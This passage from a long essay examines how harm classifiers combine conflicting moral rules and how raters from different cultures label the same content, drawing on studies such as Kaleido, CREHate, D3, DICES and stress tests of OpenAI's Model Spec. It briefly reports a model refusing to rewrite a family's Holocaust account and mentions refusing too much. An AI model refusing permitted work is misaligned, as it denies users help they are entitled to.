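- It is OK to want to take revenge.

A reader could accept all four rules at once and sensibly conclude that both people behaved badly and that the narrator's anger is understandable. The punch is wrong under the rule about injury, and the friend's behavior is wrong under the rules about stealing and betrayal. The rule about revenge excuses the wish for it but not the punch. But a classifier has to reduce this to one label, which leaves out the theft if it is "needs caution" and the punch if it is "safe".

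Forbes and colleagues also discuss someone who wants to call the police on a neighbour, for whom reporting a crime conflicts with being a good neighbour. They add that calling might be worse if the neighbour is African American, because of racial profiling. So the balance between two rules can depend on a fact that appears in neither rule.

### Four ways to force a single label

A designer can turn conflicting rules into one label by retrieving a single rule, applying the strictest one, ranking the rules, or weighting and summing them. To compare these methods, take the two messages about Grandma's letter and add the fact that she once asked never to hear bad news from a doctor. Suppose a classifier has four rules, with the invented labels and weights below. A minus sign marks a rule that counts against the relatives' plan.

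| Rule | Label if this rule alone decides | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to lie to your family | Needs caution | −0.8 |
| It is wrong to hide someone's mail | Unsafe | −0.3 |
| It is kind to spare a dying person distress | Safe | +0.5 |
| You should respect a sick person's wishes | Safe | +0.4 |

When the software retrieves only one rule, it picks the one whose wording is closest to the conversation and ignores the rest. "Hide the letter" is closest to the rule about mail, so the label is "unsafe". If the relative had described the same plan as "Don't tell her the truth", the software would probably have retrieved the rule about lying and chosen the label "needs caution".

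**Letting the strictest rule win.** The label is again "unsafe", and it would stay that way even if the operators added fifty rules in the relatives' favour, because under this method a new rule can make a label stricter but never milder. This is sensible for emergencies and resembles how ProsocialDialog handled "needs intervention" votes, where one rater was enough. It works badly for a long list of rules that covers both emergencies and manners.

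**Ranking the rules.** The highest-ranked rule that applies decides the case. The label is "safe" if the operators rank a sick person's wishes first, and "needs caution" if they rank honesty first. A ranking is easy to publish and check, but it ignores degree. If honesty ranks first, even a trivial lie outweighs any kindness, however great. This is one reason to share Ross's doubts about fixed rankings.

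**Weighting and summing.** The classifier adds up the weights and labels the exchange "safe" if the total is zero or more. Here the total is −0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.2, which gives "needs caution". If the operators changed the weight for honesty from −0.8 to −0.5, the total would be +0.1, which gives "safe". Unlike the other methods, this one can allow for a small lie that serves a great kindness. But it needs the common scale that Berlin thought didn't exist, and somebody has to choose the weights.

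The sum also depends on how the rules are worded. Suppose the list with the lower honesty weight gains the rule "Relatives should be honest with one another", also at −0.5. The total falls from +0.1 to −0.4, although the new rule only mentions honesty a second time.

Between them, the four methods gave the exchange all three labels, although nothing about Grandma, the letter or the relatives changed. A user who sees only "needs caution" can't tell whether the label reflects a fact about the conversation or a decision about how to combine rules.

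### Adding up values

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the weighted sum properly in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They wanted a model that could list the considerations on both sides of a choice. They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's website and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, list the relevant values, rights and duties. This produced 218,000 entries, and all three human raters approved of 91% of those they checked.

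The model they trained on this data, Kaleido, estimates how relevant each consideration is and whether it supports or opposes the action. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. For a driver who honks ten times after another car cuts in, courtesy opposes the honking, while safety and a "duty to express displeasure" support it.

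Kaleido can also reach a verdict by adding these up:

S(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action, v runs through the values, rights and duties on the list, R is the relevance of each, and V is positive if v supports the action and negative if v opposes it. Anyone can inspect the list, and a user can set a consideration's weight to zero. Kaleido also removes near-duplicates, which should reduce the problem of counting honesty twice.

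The sum correctly predicted 48.2% of the judgements from Social Chemistry, barely better than the 46.7% from always giving the most common answer. Adjusting its outputs to fit the dataset raised this to 63.0%, still well below Delphi's 78.0%. The sum did much better on ETHICS, a dataset of clearer moral cases, scoring 77.9% against 51.6% for the most common answer.

The relevance weights may be part of the problem, because they are rough even in a careful version of the method. Kaleido learned relevance from the considerations GPT-4 had listed for each situation, and its scores correlated only weakly with the share of people who found a consideration relevant (between 0.25 and 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match).

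Kaleido was more successful at detecting hard cases. Sorensen and colleagues measured the entropy of its verdicts, which is high when probability is spread evenly across answers and low when it is concentrated on one. They compared 687 clear moral dilemmas with 680 ambiguous ones. They also compared Social Chemistry rules that workers thought nearly everyone accepts with rules they thought fewer than half of people accept. In both comparisons, cases with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although the model hadn't been trained to detect this.

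Sorensen and colleagues tested whether Kaleido, a model built to find both sides, would invent a defence for anything. They wrote 20 extreme cases, ten terrible actions and ten good ones, and Kaleido produced no support for the terrible ones and no objections to the good ones. Twenty cases is a small test, but the result is encouraging. For moderation, the entropy looks more useful than the sum, since an operator could send divided cases to a person. However, Sorensen and colleagues say they don't endorse using their data for "speech policing".

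### When one side is missing from the data

All four methods need rules on both sides of a conflict, but the data often lacks them. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) used 9,663 Social Chemistry situations from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Lee and Goldwasser noticed that many situations had only a few rules of thumb, and that in most of these the rules supported only one side.

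The people on the forum were less one-sided. Lee and Goldwasser collected verdicts on these situations from the forum's 30 most active commenters, of which 9,817 called the behaviour acceptable and 4,574 unacceptable. In one thread, a writer refused to give up a pet for the sake of a partner's daughter's health, which one commenter condemned and another defended.

To fill the gap, Lee and Goldwasser reversed the judgement in existing rules, for instance changing "it is okay" to "it is not okay" while keeping the action the same. This gave their model both verdicts to choose from, which was enough for their purpose of predicting what each commenter would say. But it doesn't supply the missing reason, because reversing "it is wrong to lie to your family" only gives "it is okay to lie to your family", which few people believe. The relatives need a different rule, about kindness or a patient's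 wishes. If no worker wrote one, the data won't contain the conflict for any method to resolve.

### Stress tests of longer rulebooks

A longer document written by specialists might do better than a crowd's one-line rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the version of OpenAI's Model Spec then in force.

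The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real use. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. They also wrote versions in which the user strongly favours one value. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 scenarios and analysed about 300,000 of them.

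Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000.

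Models from different companies might well disagree because their makers want different things, so the more telling test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, itself one of the five, judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most of these judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one of five answers failed | All five answers failed |
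|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all fail, the rules are probably at fault, since consistent rules should allow at least one of them. In some cases, they found that the rules directly contradict each other. When a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, answering breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

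The table also shows that even in the sample of scenarios that divided OpenAI's own models, at least one of the five answers passed about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues built these artificial scenarios to force a conflict, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into one.

The judges had trouble too, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a statistic similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while OpenAI's o3 failed 35.5%. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five answers failed by majority vote 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the figure rose about fivefold to 49.4%, although the answers and rules were the same.

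Some of the judges' disputes resemble the one about Grandma's letter. A parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one in which every statement was broadly correct. The judge o3 accepted this because the course contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet treated the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. The grandson who talks only about blood pressure raises the same question about omission. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis for friends, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing the user's own best interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that people are allowed to have their own family's material rewritten. Both judges had the full rules and could cite a passage in support.

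### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI has since tried to give more guidance for such cases in its Model Spec, the most detailed public attempt by an AI company to set out what a model should do when rules conflict or don't cover a case. The Spec covers the behaviour of OpenAI's chatbots. It doesn't determine what label a forum post receives, because monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies are separate.

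Before the latest revision, the Spec relied mainly on ranking instructions by authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Safety limits come first and nobody can override them, but a user or developer can override defaults, such as being objective, with explicit instructions. This makes defaults different from rules of thumb in Schauer's sense, which give way when they misfire. Ranking by authority can't settle a conflict between two principles at the same level.

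OpenAI accepts that general principles are not enough on their own. It wrote in March 2026 that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", and gave the example of honesty conflicting with warmth. It wants its models to be polite, but not to tell white lies that amount to flattery and go against the user's interests. This rule is specific enough that people who think a kind lie is sometimes a duty can see exactly where they disagree with it.

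On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

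The new text warns against two opposite mistakes: following instructions only literally, which will fail in cases users didn't foresee, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. OpenAI says the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. If a relative asks for help with the letter, the model might ask whether Grandma ever said what she wanted to know, and mention that she may have affairs to settle.

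This seems better than a bare "needs caution", but it works because the person deciding is usually the person affected. Here the relatives are the users, and Grandma isn't part of the conversation. Newsroom America describes human agency in the Spec as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Respecting the relatives' choice serves their agency, but hiding a diagnosis from Grandma reduces hers unless she chose not to know.

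The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions, makes a more general complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He observes that few people would object to the five values but that they often conflict, and that several principles already support the answers to many of the new examples. Such examples teach a model little about hard cases. This matters because a list of values, like a list of rules of thumb, leaves the weighing to whoever applies it, and OpenAI could use worked examples to show how it wants its models to weigh them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. It is trying out new ways of training them in the five values and has promised to publish the results.

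## How raters from different cultures judge the same words

Whether a company writes a single rule or a list of values, someone has to decide which messages violate it, and people from different places often disagree about the same words. Most projects keep only the majority label. How badly this misrepresents people depends on who the raters are and how much of their disagreement comes from culture.

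### How a majority label overrules a group

Suppose 100 raters label the two messages about Grandma's letter. In group A, 56 of the 80 raters (70%) object, and in group B, 2 of the 20 (10%) object. Since 58% of all raters object, the majority label is "harmful", although 90% of group B disagrees. A model trained on this label gets no information about the disagreement and learns to flag such messages from everybody, including the families in group B.

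The result depends on the mix of raters. If a is the share who belong to group A, the share who object is

0.7a + 0.1(1 − a)

This exceeds one half only when a is more than two-thirds. With equal numbers from both groups, 40% would object and the label would be "harmless", which overrules most of group A instead. The label changes only because the company recruited a different mix of people, not because anyone changed their mind or edited the rule.

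Even if all 20 members of group B objected to a remark, the label would be "harmless" if only 10% of group A objected, because just 28 of the 100 raters would have objected. So a majority label can cause false alarms for a small group on one topic and missed harms on another. The groups needn't come from different countries, since speakers of a minority dialect can be outvoted in their own country.

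Real projects rarely have 100 raters for each item. Three to five is typical, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If a company drew three raters at random from the pool above, there would be about a 51% chance that none belonged to group B.

Aroyo and colleagues collected far more ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of their dataset, DICES, 173 raters from the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Larger samples give more precise estimates. If half of a population would object to a conversation, an estimate of that share from five raters has a standard error (a typical miss) of about 22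 percentage points, compared with about 5 points from 104 raters.

DICES keeps the whole distribution of votes, so anyone using it can tell a 58–42 split from a consensus. Aroyo and colleagues call the differences between groups "diversity" rather than "bias" because they don't want to assume that a difference is an error.

### Should a dying patient know?

The percentages for groups A and B are invented, but researchers have asked people something close to the question about Grandma. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) reports interviews with 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that the patient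 will probably die, and who should decide about life support.

| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide on life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family, and the groups disagreed only about telling the patient. If 80 European Americans and 20 Korean Americans with these opinions voted on whether to tell a patient that she was dying, about 62% would say yes, although 65% of the Korean Americans would not.

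This is good evidence that the grandmother example is plausible, but only indirect evidence about harm labels, because the interviewers asked what a doctor should do. Someone might want the doctor to keep quiet and still object to relatives hiding an old woman's mail.

The differences within each group are also large. About a third of Korean Americans wanted the patient to know that death was likely. Among Mexican Americans, 62% of those who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" agreed, compared with 44% of the rest. Only 25% of Korean Americans aged 81 or over favoured telling a patient the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger ones. Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask each patient what she wants to know, and say they weren't arguing for separate moral rules for Korean Americans and European Americans.

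Norms also change within a culture. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them. The supposedly American rule that a patient must know took hold only between those years.

More recent research suggests that support for disclosure depends on the type of bad news. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, found that 90.5% of participants wanted patients to know their diagnosis. But only 36.3% of patients, 25.3% of the general public and 6.7% of healthcare providers favoured disclosing a poor prognosis. "The doctors say Grandma is dying" is a prognosis, but a rule about lying to family applies equally to diagnoses and prognoses.

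In China, families often decide what a cancer patient is told about the diagnosis. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* reports interviews with 41 relatives of Chinese cancer patients, who described deciding as a family, negotiating with doctors and adjusting what they told the patient as treatment went on. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a literature review, describes a dispute among Chinese bioethicists over withholding the diagnosis. Some argue that Confucian ideas about the family support it, while others point out that Confucianism also values truthfulness. The review adds that some patients work out the truth but pretend not to know, to spare their relatives distress.

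Patients and relatives from the same culture may also disagree about disclosure. Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, questioned 250 cancer patients and 250 family caregivers at a hospital in Mumbai and found significant differences in their preferences. Recruiting raters from an elderly patient's culture would therefore not be enough to represent the patient's views, especially if most of the raters were two generations younger.

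### One set of posts, five countries

Rating studies test more directly whether people from different countries would give the same words the same label. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing dataset that mainly reflects North America. The other 600 came from searching Reddit and YouTube for words that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa associated with hatred of local groups. Five raters from each of those countries, and five from the United States, labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority vote among each country's five raters became that country's label.

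All five countries had the same label for 56.2% of the posts, and one country differed from the other four on another 25.5%. The countries' labels split three to two on the remaining 18% or so. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

Any two groups of five people will sometimes disagree, wherever they come from. To test whether chance could explain the disagreement between countries, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five from the 25 raters of each post, and compared the groups' majority labels, repeating this 100,000 times. Pairs of countries agreed less than pairs of random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower agreement between countries.

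Nationality may not fully explain the differences, though. Lee and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, Tictag in Singapore and Prolific in the other three countries. Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, which might partly reflect who works on Tictag.

One post from Singapore complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and British raters labelled it as hate, but most Singaporean raters did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the Singaporean majority label could be hiding their objections, just as the label for Grandma's letter hid group B's view. The labels alone therefore don't show that Singaporeans understood the remark and the others raised a false alarm.

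Other disagreements have less to do with values. Lee and colleagues attributed disagreements mainly to different readings of sarcasm and to raters' personal bias on divisive topics. A rater who misses a joke may still judge jokes by the same standard as other raters. The figures also come from posts that the researchers selected because many were likely to be hateful, so raters from different countries would probably disagree less often about ordinary conversation.

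### Countries, regions and individual people

The largest of these studies is D3, which Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and had each person rate 40 of 4,554 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each comment.

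On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

The regional differences are statistically reliable but small. The highest and lowest regional averages are about 0.4 of a point apart, while ratings within those regions typically varied by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Knowing that a rater lives in Brazil therefore only slightly helps predict what they will object to.

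They also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values. Two of the values, Care (avoiding harm to other people) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. A person who scored one point above their country's average for Care tended to rate comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Countries' average scores had no significant effect.

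Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individuals' own values and less on their country's norms. Their evidence that individuals differ far more than countries is much stronger than their evidence about why. The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between individuals, including how freely they use the top of the scale, and the moral questionnaire accounts for only part of it. The estimate for a country's average Care score, 0.27, was larger than the one for individuals, but with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

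Half the study's participants saw a note defining "extremely offensive" language as, roughly, profanity or rude and hurtful words meant to insult someone. Regional differences were smaller in that half but remained significant. This matters for written policies because raters given the same definition still applied it differently. A definition of every point on the scale might have reduced the differences further.

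Raters in China gave far lower offensiveness ratings than those in any other country, averaging below 0.6. But two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country, so Davani and colleagues can't tell whether the low ratings reflect Chinese norms or this particular group of people. Their main results hold without the Chinese data.

Davani and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. The scores correlated most strongly with the majority ratings in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those in Oceania and the Sinosphere. If a classifier mainly reflected its American customers, its scores should match North American raters best. The researchers suggest the pattern may arise because much of the world's crowdwork comes from poorer countries. They also cite an earlier study in which labels for social acceptability and hate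 speech best matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. So it isn't safe to assume that a classifier has Western norms because a Western company sells it.

All the participants were fluent in English and took part online. In Egypt or Vietnam, such people may be quite unlike the rest of the population, so the study could understate how much the countries differ.

### Chatbot replies relabelled in Nigeria and India

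*DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) describes DiaSafety, an earlier dataset of chatbot replies, as labelled by Westerners. The researchers had people from Nigeria and India relabel 1,095 of its exchanges, each made up of one user message and one reply. A reply counts as unsafe if it is toxic, agrees with something toxic, or gives advice that should come from a professional such as a doctor.

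The number of unsafe replies rose from 501 to 959.

| Type of problem | Exchanges | Unsafe in the original | Unsafe after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised expertise | 259 | 36% | 81% |
| Agreement with toxic remarks | 294 | 49% | 80% |
| Ignoring a risk | 193 | 49% | 89% |
| Biased opinion | 221 | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 128 | 55% | 96% |

Several features of the study weaken the evidence for this apparently huge cultural gap. Ajayi and colleagues had only six raters, three per country, all unpaid volunteers. Four of the six lived outside the country where they were born. Three votes were enough to label a reply "unsafe", so a tie counted as unsafe. The three Nigerians often disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was only 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the three Indians).

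The original labels aren't purely the judgements of Westerners either. For the first two types of problem in the table, which cover about half the exchanges, DiaSafety used classifiers, and people checked only 200 examples. This can't explain the whole increase, because the share of unsafe replies also rose in the other three categories combined, from about 49% to 95%.

The raters also had to give reasons, which are more informative than the totals. In one disputed exchange, a user asked whether steroids were necessary for a type of pneumonia. The chatbot replied that it wasn't sure, but that without them the user's blood pressure would "skyrocket". The new raters were alarmed that the chatbot gave medical advice that might be wrong. Many people in Galway or Chicago would surely agree, so the original label may simply have been poor.

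The raters also differed over replies that were not offensive themselves but failed to object to an offensive message. The new raters often treated the failure to object as agreement. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures prefer confronting bad behaviour to tactfully ignoring it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and people's expectations of chatbots may also have changed in the three years since the original dataset appeared.

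In another exchange, the chatbot made a bitter joke about how opponents of abortion regard pregnant women. The original label was "safe", but all six new raters chose "unsafe". Ajayi and colleagues write that the raters missed the sarcasm. However, one of the Nigerian raters understood the joke and still objected, explaining that the sarcastic reply could upset people.

Ajayi and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the exchanges, and they report that its labels were closest to the original, Western ones. They measured agreement with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. GPT-4o's labels scored 0.43 against the original labels, 0.42 against the Nigerian majority's and 0.34 against the Indian majority's. The difference between 0.43 and 0.42 is far too small to show that GPT-4o agrees more with the Western labels than with the Nigerian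 ones.

### Does culture matter beyond age, gender and ethnicity?

If the raters in one country are young and those in another are middle-aged, an apparent difference between the countries might really be a difference in age. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of country and demographics across many datasets. Their literature search found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets, including CREHate, D3 and the larger part of DICES, reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. That leaves little material for answering the question, though it doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of safety datasets qualify, since many of the other records may not have been sets of ratings.

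They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales according to answers to the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. The map groups countries into cultural zones that don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

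Saakyan and colleagues started with a simple model of each rating:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is the rating that person i gives to item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how strict the person is in general, v_j is how bad most people find the item, and ε_ij is the remainder. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally the person's cultural zone. If the zone still helps to predict ratings, it carries information that the demographics don't.

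It helped in six of the eight datasets. One exception was NLPositionality, a hate speech dataset in which 97% of raters came from a single zone, so there was little to compare. The other was DIVE, a dataset about AI-generated images.

Adding cultural zones to the demographics reduced the variance between raters (the spread of u_i) by only 4.64% on average. Much of that average comes from one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. CulturalFrames concerns stereotypes in generated images and doesn't record ethnicity, and raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. Without this dataset, the average falls to about 2.7%. In CREHate, the reduction was 1.1%. Demographics alone also explained little of the variance, reducing it by 5.25%, about the same as cultural zones alone.

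Like the results of Davani and colleagues, these results suggest that most of the differences between raters are not differences between cultures. But both analyses mainly measure whether one culture is stricter *on average*. Suppose raters in one zone object to insults against the clergy, and raters in another object equally often to insults against gay people. The two zones would have the same average rating, so zone would appear to explain nothing, even though the two groups disagree about nearly every comment on either subject. Researchers have to compare ratings of individual comments to detect this kind of disagreement.

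### Comments that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues did this by dividing the map into four quadrants, such as "secular and self-expression" or "traditional and survival". They call an item culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. If a company had no raters from that quadrant, the item would get the label "safe".

For each quadrant with at least three raters, the score uses an estimate of the probability that a majority of the people there would call the item unsafe. This estimate is cautious when there are few votes. A quadrant's score is its own probability multiplied by the probability that each of the other quadrants would not call the item unsafe. The item counts as sensitive if any quadrant scores above 0.5.

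One example is a comment from D3 that asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant judged it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. From these judgments, the method gives a probability of 0.984 that most people in the traditional quadrant would object and 0.998 that most people in the secular one would not. The score for these two quadrants alone is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

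The disagreement can also go the other way. A comment in CREHate congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant judged it harmful, but only one of five from the secular, survival quadrant did. The votes can't show whether a platform should have different rules for the two places.

By this measure, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive:

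- 13.9% in DIVE
- 13.1% in DICES
- 11.1% in CREHate
- 10.9% in D3
- 3.0% in Severity, which has only 66 items

(NLPositionality had just nine usable items, one of them sensitive, and CulturalFrames and PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations, didn't allow the comparison.)

A score of 0.5 is a lenient requirement. If two of three raters in one quadrant object and none of the three in another do, the score is 0.64. Six people are therefore enough to make an item "culturally sensitive", and six others from the same places might not give the same result. When Saakyan and colleagues required a score of 0.7, the average share of sensitive items fell from 10.5% to 3.4%, and at 0.9 it was 0.4%. A test like the one for CREHate, with random groups instead of quadrants, would show how many sensitive items chance alone produces.

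The threshold for an unsafe vote may also be low. On most rating scales, Saakyan and colleagues counted anything above "completely safe" as unsafe, to avoid missing harm. A rater who found the remark about the Church very slightly offensive would therefore have counted as an objector.

Most importantly for Grandma's relatives, the 10% figure includes only missed harms, which are items a company would wrongly pass if it left out the one quadrant that objects. The study doesn't estimate how often the opposite happens, when one quadrant considers a message harmless and the others outvote it. The relatives are in that situation if most raters come from places where hiding a prognosis is unacceptable.

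A company could eliminate the missed harms counted in the study by labelling an item unsafe whenever any quadrant objects. The remark about the Church would then be labelled unsafe everywhere, including for the people who saw nothing wrong with it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship and to chatbots that refuse too much. They suggest adapting the model to the place where people use it.

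All these studies use countries as crude stand-ins for cultures. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a single quadrant can contain societies as different as those of the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. A country also contains many cultures. Everyone in the 1995 survey about telling patients the truth lived in Los Angeles County, so a dataset that recorded only country of residence would have labelled all four ethnic groups American. Country of birth or of longest residence, which Saakyan and colleagues prefer, would separate some of these groups. It would not distinguish Mexican Americans who mostly speak English from those who mostly speak Spanish, although language made a clear difference to their answers.

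### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting raters from every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They took 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES and had four models predict whether the majority in each quadrant would find an item unsafe. They trained two of the models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the data. They gave the other two, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of the quadrants' values and told them to answer as a rater from each quadrant.

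The baseline for the models was a trivial method that answers "unsafe" every time. Performance was measured by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unsafe items without flagging many safe ones. The models beat the baseline on DICES and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. They did worst on the secular/survival and traditional/self-expression quadrants.

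Saakyan and colleagues conclude that such models shouldn't replace human raters. That seems right for the four models tested, but all were small, and the two that worked from a description ran at low effort, so the test is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A better model would still need checking against real people from each quadrant, so using it wouldn't avoid the expense of human raters.

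In a second, easier test, the models had to find the items that human raters from several cultures should review. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3 from 485 rated safe in every quadrant. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging every comment would score 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant.

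Saakyan and colleagues recommend this kind of triage when money is short. But the gain is modest, and real collections are harder than the test because only about one comment in ten is sensitive, compared with one in two in the test. The skill also didn't carry over from models trained on D3 to CREHate or DICES. An operator would have to pay raters from several cultures to label a good number of its own messages before a model could help choose the rest.

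## Which cultural differences a harm rule should respect

When raters in two countries label the same post differently, it is tempting to conclude that each country should have its own rule. The reasoning has three steps:

1. People in two cultures judge a message differently.
2. The message is therefore wrong in one culture and acceptable in the other.
3. A harm classifier should therefore use a different rule in each.

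The first step is a claim about what people think. The second is a form of moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines as the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. The third is a claim about tolerance. Neither the second nor the third follows from the step before it.

The second step doesn't follow because one side may be mistaken. Americans disagreed about slavery before the Civil War, and hardly anyone now concludes that it was right for the slaveholders. Disagreement also fits other theories. A sceptic can take it as a sign that nobody knows any moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers have also used disagreement to support realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. A relativist therefore has to show that some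 disagreements would remain among reasonable, well-informed people, and that relativism explains them better than other theories do.

Relativism does not lead to tolerance either. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, "people ought to tolerate other cultures" may be true in one society and false in another. A universalist, who thinks some moral judgements hold everywhere, can support tolerance. She might think Grandma's relatives are wrong to hide the letter, yet not want a forum to label their messages harmful, because some wrongs fall outside a moderator's role.

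### Meanings, facts and values

Differences in meaning are the easiest to accommodate. In Spain, *coger* is the ordinary verb for catching a bus, but in Mexico it is a vulgar word for having sex. A forum that bans sexual remarks to strangers can apply that one rule in both countries and still label the same sentence differently. A universalist has no reason to object, because only the Mexican reader has received a sexual remark.

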